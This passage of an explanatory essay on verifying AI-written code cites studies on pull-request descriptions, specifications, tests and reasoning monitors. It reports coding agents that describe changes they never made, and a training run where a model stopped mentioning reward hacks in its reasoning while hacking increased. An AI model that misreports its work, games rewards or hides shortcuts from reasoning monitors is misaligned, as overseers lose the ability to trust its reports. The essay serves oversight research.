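For code, that is too strict. An AI might say that it left `split` without a check for zero people because the app already requires at least one guest. The user can test this by trying to split a bill without adding any guests. If the app refuses, the user can rely on that behaviour even if the AI never thought about it while writing `split`. But relying on the claim about libraries to avoid checking the other nine only makes sense if the AI really does choose libraries that way.

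### Pull requests that describe missing work

Coding agents usually report their work in the description of a pull request. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,247 of these descriptions with the changes the agents had made. It scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code (30% of the score), whether the agent had changed the kinds of file the description mentioned (40%), and whether its language suited the type of task (30%). For example, a description that mentions new tests loses points if no test file has changed. The paper flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as clear mismatches.

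The true rate is probably higher. When two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, 74% of those the score had flagged were real mismatches, but the score had caught only 55% of all the real mismatches. If the same held for the whole collection, about 2.4% of the descriptions would be clear mismatches. This is a rough estimate because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The score also can't detect a false claim about what an edit achieved if the agent changed the right file. For example, an agent might edit the bill splitter and write "fixed the missing cent" when the cent is still missing.

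The researchers also sorted 432 pull requests with partial or clear mismatches by type. In 45.4% the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished. The rate of clear mismatches ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, though these are older versions of both. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty pull requests and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the missing changes may be abandoned work rather than false claims of success.

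Projects accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80% of the rest, so reviewers may have caught many of the problems. A user who approves whatever the agent submits doesn't have that protection. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, people's descriptions scored slightly lower than agents' for similarity to the code, so they are not obviously better.

None of these figures shows whether the reasons in a description are true. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) suggests one way they could be false. It advises developers to train agents to consider the whole change when describing it, instead of just combining the messages they wrote for each step. Suppose an agent adds a feature that makes friends take turns paying the extra cent, then removes it because it causes an error. A description that combines the messages could still say that the agent redesigned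 the app to make repeated bills fairer.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can reveal things that its final report leaves out, such as a plan to delete a failing test. Training can make this reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

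According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of hacking-related words fell by 61% over the course of training, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell from 89 to 80. As the problem got worse, someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large one.

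In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so these rates do not apply to Gemini 4 Argon. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

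Even without such a penalty, a model may be able to control what its reasoning reveals. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its written reasoning better than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark that measures this did not exist yet.

According to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. But a model that takes fewer shortcuts can still hide more of them if it admits to them less often. For example, a model that takes shortcuts on 2% of tasks and never mentions them hides twice as many as a model that takes shortcuts on 10% of tasks and mentions nine out of ten.

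### Correct code with a false history

A program can be correct even if the AI's account of how it wrote the program is false. The proof that the repaired bill splitter's shares add up to the total depends only on the code and the usual assumptions about the tools and the computer, so it holds whether the AI worked out the method, copied it from a similar program or guessed. If the AI falsely claims to have tested the function on a thousand bills, the user loses a reason to trust the function, but the proof is unaffected.

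An accurate explanation doesn't make a program correct either. The AI might explain that it dropped the remainder in the original function because the user asked for a fair split and it took "fair" to mean equal shares. Even if that is true, the function still loses a cent, though the explanation would show the user which word the AI had misunderstood.

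## Using the methods to check one another

A specification can leave something out, a scanner can miss a fault and an explanation can be false. Using all three methods catches more faults than using one only if they miss different faults. If each method misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, but if they all miss the same faults, the chance is still 20%.

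Even a partial overlap in what the methods miss removes most of the benefit of combining them. If half of each method's misses are faults that no method can catch, and the rest are independent, all three together miss about 10.1% of faults. A fourth method that also missed those faults would only lower this to 10.0%. Real tools do overlap in this way. If CodeQL's and Semgrep's misses on AI-written Python had been independent, about 30% of the insecure programs would have gone undetected by both, but 42% did.

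Each extra check can also reject correct code. If three methods each wrongly reject 10% of correct programs, independently of one another, a user who accepts only programs that pass all three will reject about 27% of the correct ones.

### One misreading, four copies

Code and the checks on it are especially likely to share an error when one model produces them all. An AI that takes "fairly" to mean "equally" may write a bill splitter that charges everyone the same amount, a postcondition requiring equal shares, a valid proof that the code meets it, and an explanation that everyone pays the same. All four agree, but the shares can still add up to a cent less than the bill. Checking the proof with a second kernel would not help, because the proof contains no mistake.

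Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in AI-written tests in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty AI-written programs and asked five models to write tests that would expose the faults. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the faulty program was already in the conversation as the model's own work, and 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description. Both figures are low partly because the researchers had left out the easiest faults. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make up for having seen the faulty code.

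Using several models helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models, many of them now old, solve 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer, so better models may be less useful as checks on one another.

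Having a fresh copy of the same model test its software can help more than having a different model do it. In Sion and April's *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, including one for booking rooms, and its own tests for them. The researchers ran the tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. Claude's tests caught 85% of the faults on average. A second copy of Claude, which wrote its first tests without seeing the code, caught 95%. GPT-5.5 in the same role caught 85%, though it may have been weaker at this task.

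Claude's programs were all correct, so the experiment measured gaps in its tests, not shared misreadings. But the second copy often asked about two points that the researchers had deliberately left ambiguous, and the first copy never did.

### Comparing code, specification and description

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early way of checking a program's code, formal specification and description against each other. The Dafny verifier checks that the code meets the specification. In each of five other checks, GPT-4 is given only one of the three and tries to reconstruct another, and the system compares the result with the original.

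For example, a model given only the postcondition "any two shares are equal" might write a function that charges everyone nothing. The function's results would differ from the original bill splitter's, which would show that the specification is too weak.

With up to ten tries at each check, Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct textbook programs and rejected all 240 versions in which the researchers had altered one or two of the three parts. They did not test versions with all three altered to match, partly because these would be correct programs for a different task. That makes sense if the user writes the description, as Clover assumes. But if an AI writes the description too, all three parts can match and still drop the cent.

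GPT-4 also often failed to notice when one description left out something that another included. Later systems are designed to make this comparison stricter. In *claimcheck* (2026), an AI restates the specification in plain English without seeing the user's request, so it cannot fill a gap with what the user asked for. The tool then compares the restatement with the request. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) counts a program as a success only if the proof passes and a separate check, which is not a proof, accepts the specification as a match for the request. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions that translating something back is not always a reliable test of the first translation, because a mistake in one direction can cancel a mistake in the other.

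In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to keep a model from making the same mistake twice. One of their tasks asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of the 30 specifications that one model wrote, only five were correct and eight had the same mistake of always allowing −1, so a vote among them would have chosen a wrong specification.

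One system creates two small formal languages for each task, designed so that the same specification has a different structure in each. The model writes the specification in both, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On the LiveCodeBench problems, the accepted specifications that allowed the right answers also rejected 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative. The model can still misread the request in the same way in both versions, although a disagreement between them sometimes reveals that the request is ambiguous.

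### Descriptions built from the code

An AI that describes the original bill splitter in its own words can wrongly write that the shares add up to the total. A description generated from the code by fixed rules could not contain that mistake, because it would have to give each share as the total divided by the number of people, with the remainder dropped.

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, built a system on this idea:

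1. Fixed rules translate most of a Python program into structured English. An AI writes short phrases for the parts that the rules cannot make readable, such as calls to libraries.
2. An AI compares the description with the user's request, highlights likely mismatches and asks about them. For the bill splitter, it might ask whether the app should drop leftover cents.
3. The user answers, and the AI corrects the code.
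4. A bounded checker searches for inputs that break the properties the user has approved.

The researchers first studied about 400 bugs in code written by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two experienced programmers judged that a person who doesn't know Python could recognize 82% of them in such a description. Nearly half of those bugs arose because the request left something unspecified.

The system raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the tasks. However, the "user" in these experiments was an AI model that could always look up the answer in a correct program, whereas a person may never have thought about the leftover cent.

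Eight people also tried the system, four of them with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that the AI had initially got wrong. Each person used the system for two tasks and three rival methods for the other six, so each method was tried only 16 times. Participants' success rate with the system was between the rates for simulated users with the two models. They rated the system highest for finding problems and understanding the code, but it slowed them down on short tasks.

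The number of questions could become a burden. In the larger experiments, GPT-5.4 asked about 9 questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task, and more than a third of its questions led to no change in the code. Yuan and colleagues relied on the fixed rules to keep the descriptions faithful and did not test this separately, but the phrases that the AI writes could still be wrong.

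### Inputs that demonstrate the fault

A user who cannot read code has no easy way to judge a scanner's warning, but can check a concrete wrong result, such as 33, 33 and 33 cents not adding up to 100. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, use this kind of evidence for security faults. In their system, FALCON, one AI writes scripts that attack the program, without predicting what should happen. The system runs the scripts in a sandbox and records the results. It checks for crashes, then applies 21 fixed tests for signs of a successful attack, and asks an AI only about recordings that remain unclear. It also discards scripts that fake an attack, for example by replacing the function they are supposed to test.

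To compare FALCON with other kinds of feedback, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini revise its solutions to 119 programming tasks over five rounds. Hidden tests measured how many programs both worked and were secure. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Feedback | Improvement by its own measure | Improvement on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON's demonstrated attacks | 33.3 | 25.2 |
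| CodeQL's warnings | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| An AI's opinion of the source code | 16.0 | 0 |
| AI-written attacks with predicted results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

The last two kinds of feedback indicated steady progress even though the programs got no better. Judging what a program did seems easier than judging its code. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 judged 88% of recorded runs correctly, but only 61% of programs when it read their source code.

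A program that passes FALCON's attacks may still be vulnerable to one nobody tried. The gains were much smaller when agents worked on entire software projects, where about three-quarters of the best model's changes still failed the security criteria. FALCON's fixed tests cover known kinds of security weakness, so they would not detect a lost cent.

### When one method misleads another

An AI that reviews code often receives a static analyser's findings and may accept them without checking. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool*, using a vulnerable and a repaired version of each C or C++ function. They gave AI auditors notes from an analyser, some of which they had falsified. A *false assurance* claimed that a missing safety check was present, and a *false alarm* claimed that an existing check was missing. A careful reader of the function could have refuted either claim.

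False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat recognized 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. They even raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led the model to search for the check and find it.

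When asked to check each claim separately, deepseek-chat rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings, which suggests that using an AI to filter out false alarms could discard many real warnings too.

Telling the auditor to be careful did not reliably help. One such instruction raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions when the auditor was given false assurances, but on new functions the gain was only 8 points and not statistically significant. Checking the claims in a separate step, then showing the auditor which ones the code contradicted, raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on another new set. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not significant.

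Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, so the results do not show how often real analysers mislead AI auditors. The results do suggest that notes reporting a property as verified should be checked first. An AI reviewer that receives the note "verified: shares add up to the total" may stop looking for the missing cent, even if the proof covers only bills that divide evenly.

### The bill splitter's explanation as claims

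The methods can support each other better if each one deals with a claim that it can settle. An AI might explain the repaired bill splitter by saying that it "safely splits any bill fairly, down to the last cent". That sentence combines at least four claims:

| Claim | What can settle it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The function never divides by zero. | Sound static analysis of the whole app, or a proof | A way to split a bill with no guests |
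| No cent is lost. | A proof that the shares add up to the total | Shares of 33, 33 and 33 cents for a bill of 100 |
| The shares are within a cent of each other. | A proof | Shares of 35, 33 and 32 cents |
| It is fair for the people listed first to pay the extra cents. | The user's judgement | The user's objection |

The first claim depends on the rest of the app. A proof about the function can assume there is at least one guest, but something else has to guarantee that the app never calls the function without one.

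The user needs both the second and third claims because a wrong function can satisfy one without the other. For example, a function that charges one person the whole bill loses no cents, and one that charges nobody keeps all the shares equal. Proving both claims rules out these functions for every bill that reaches `split`, but the app could still pass `split` the wrong amount.

A proof or a few trial runs can confirm the factual part of the fourth claim, that the people listed first pay the extra cents. The user decides whether that is fair, and the easiest way to ask is with a single case, as in interactive specification: "Three of you split $1.00. Is it all right if the first person on the list always pays the extra cent?" If the user wants the friends to take turns instead, the AI can make that a new requirement and try to prove that the app meets it.
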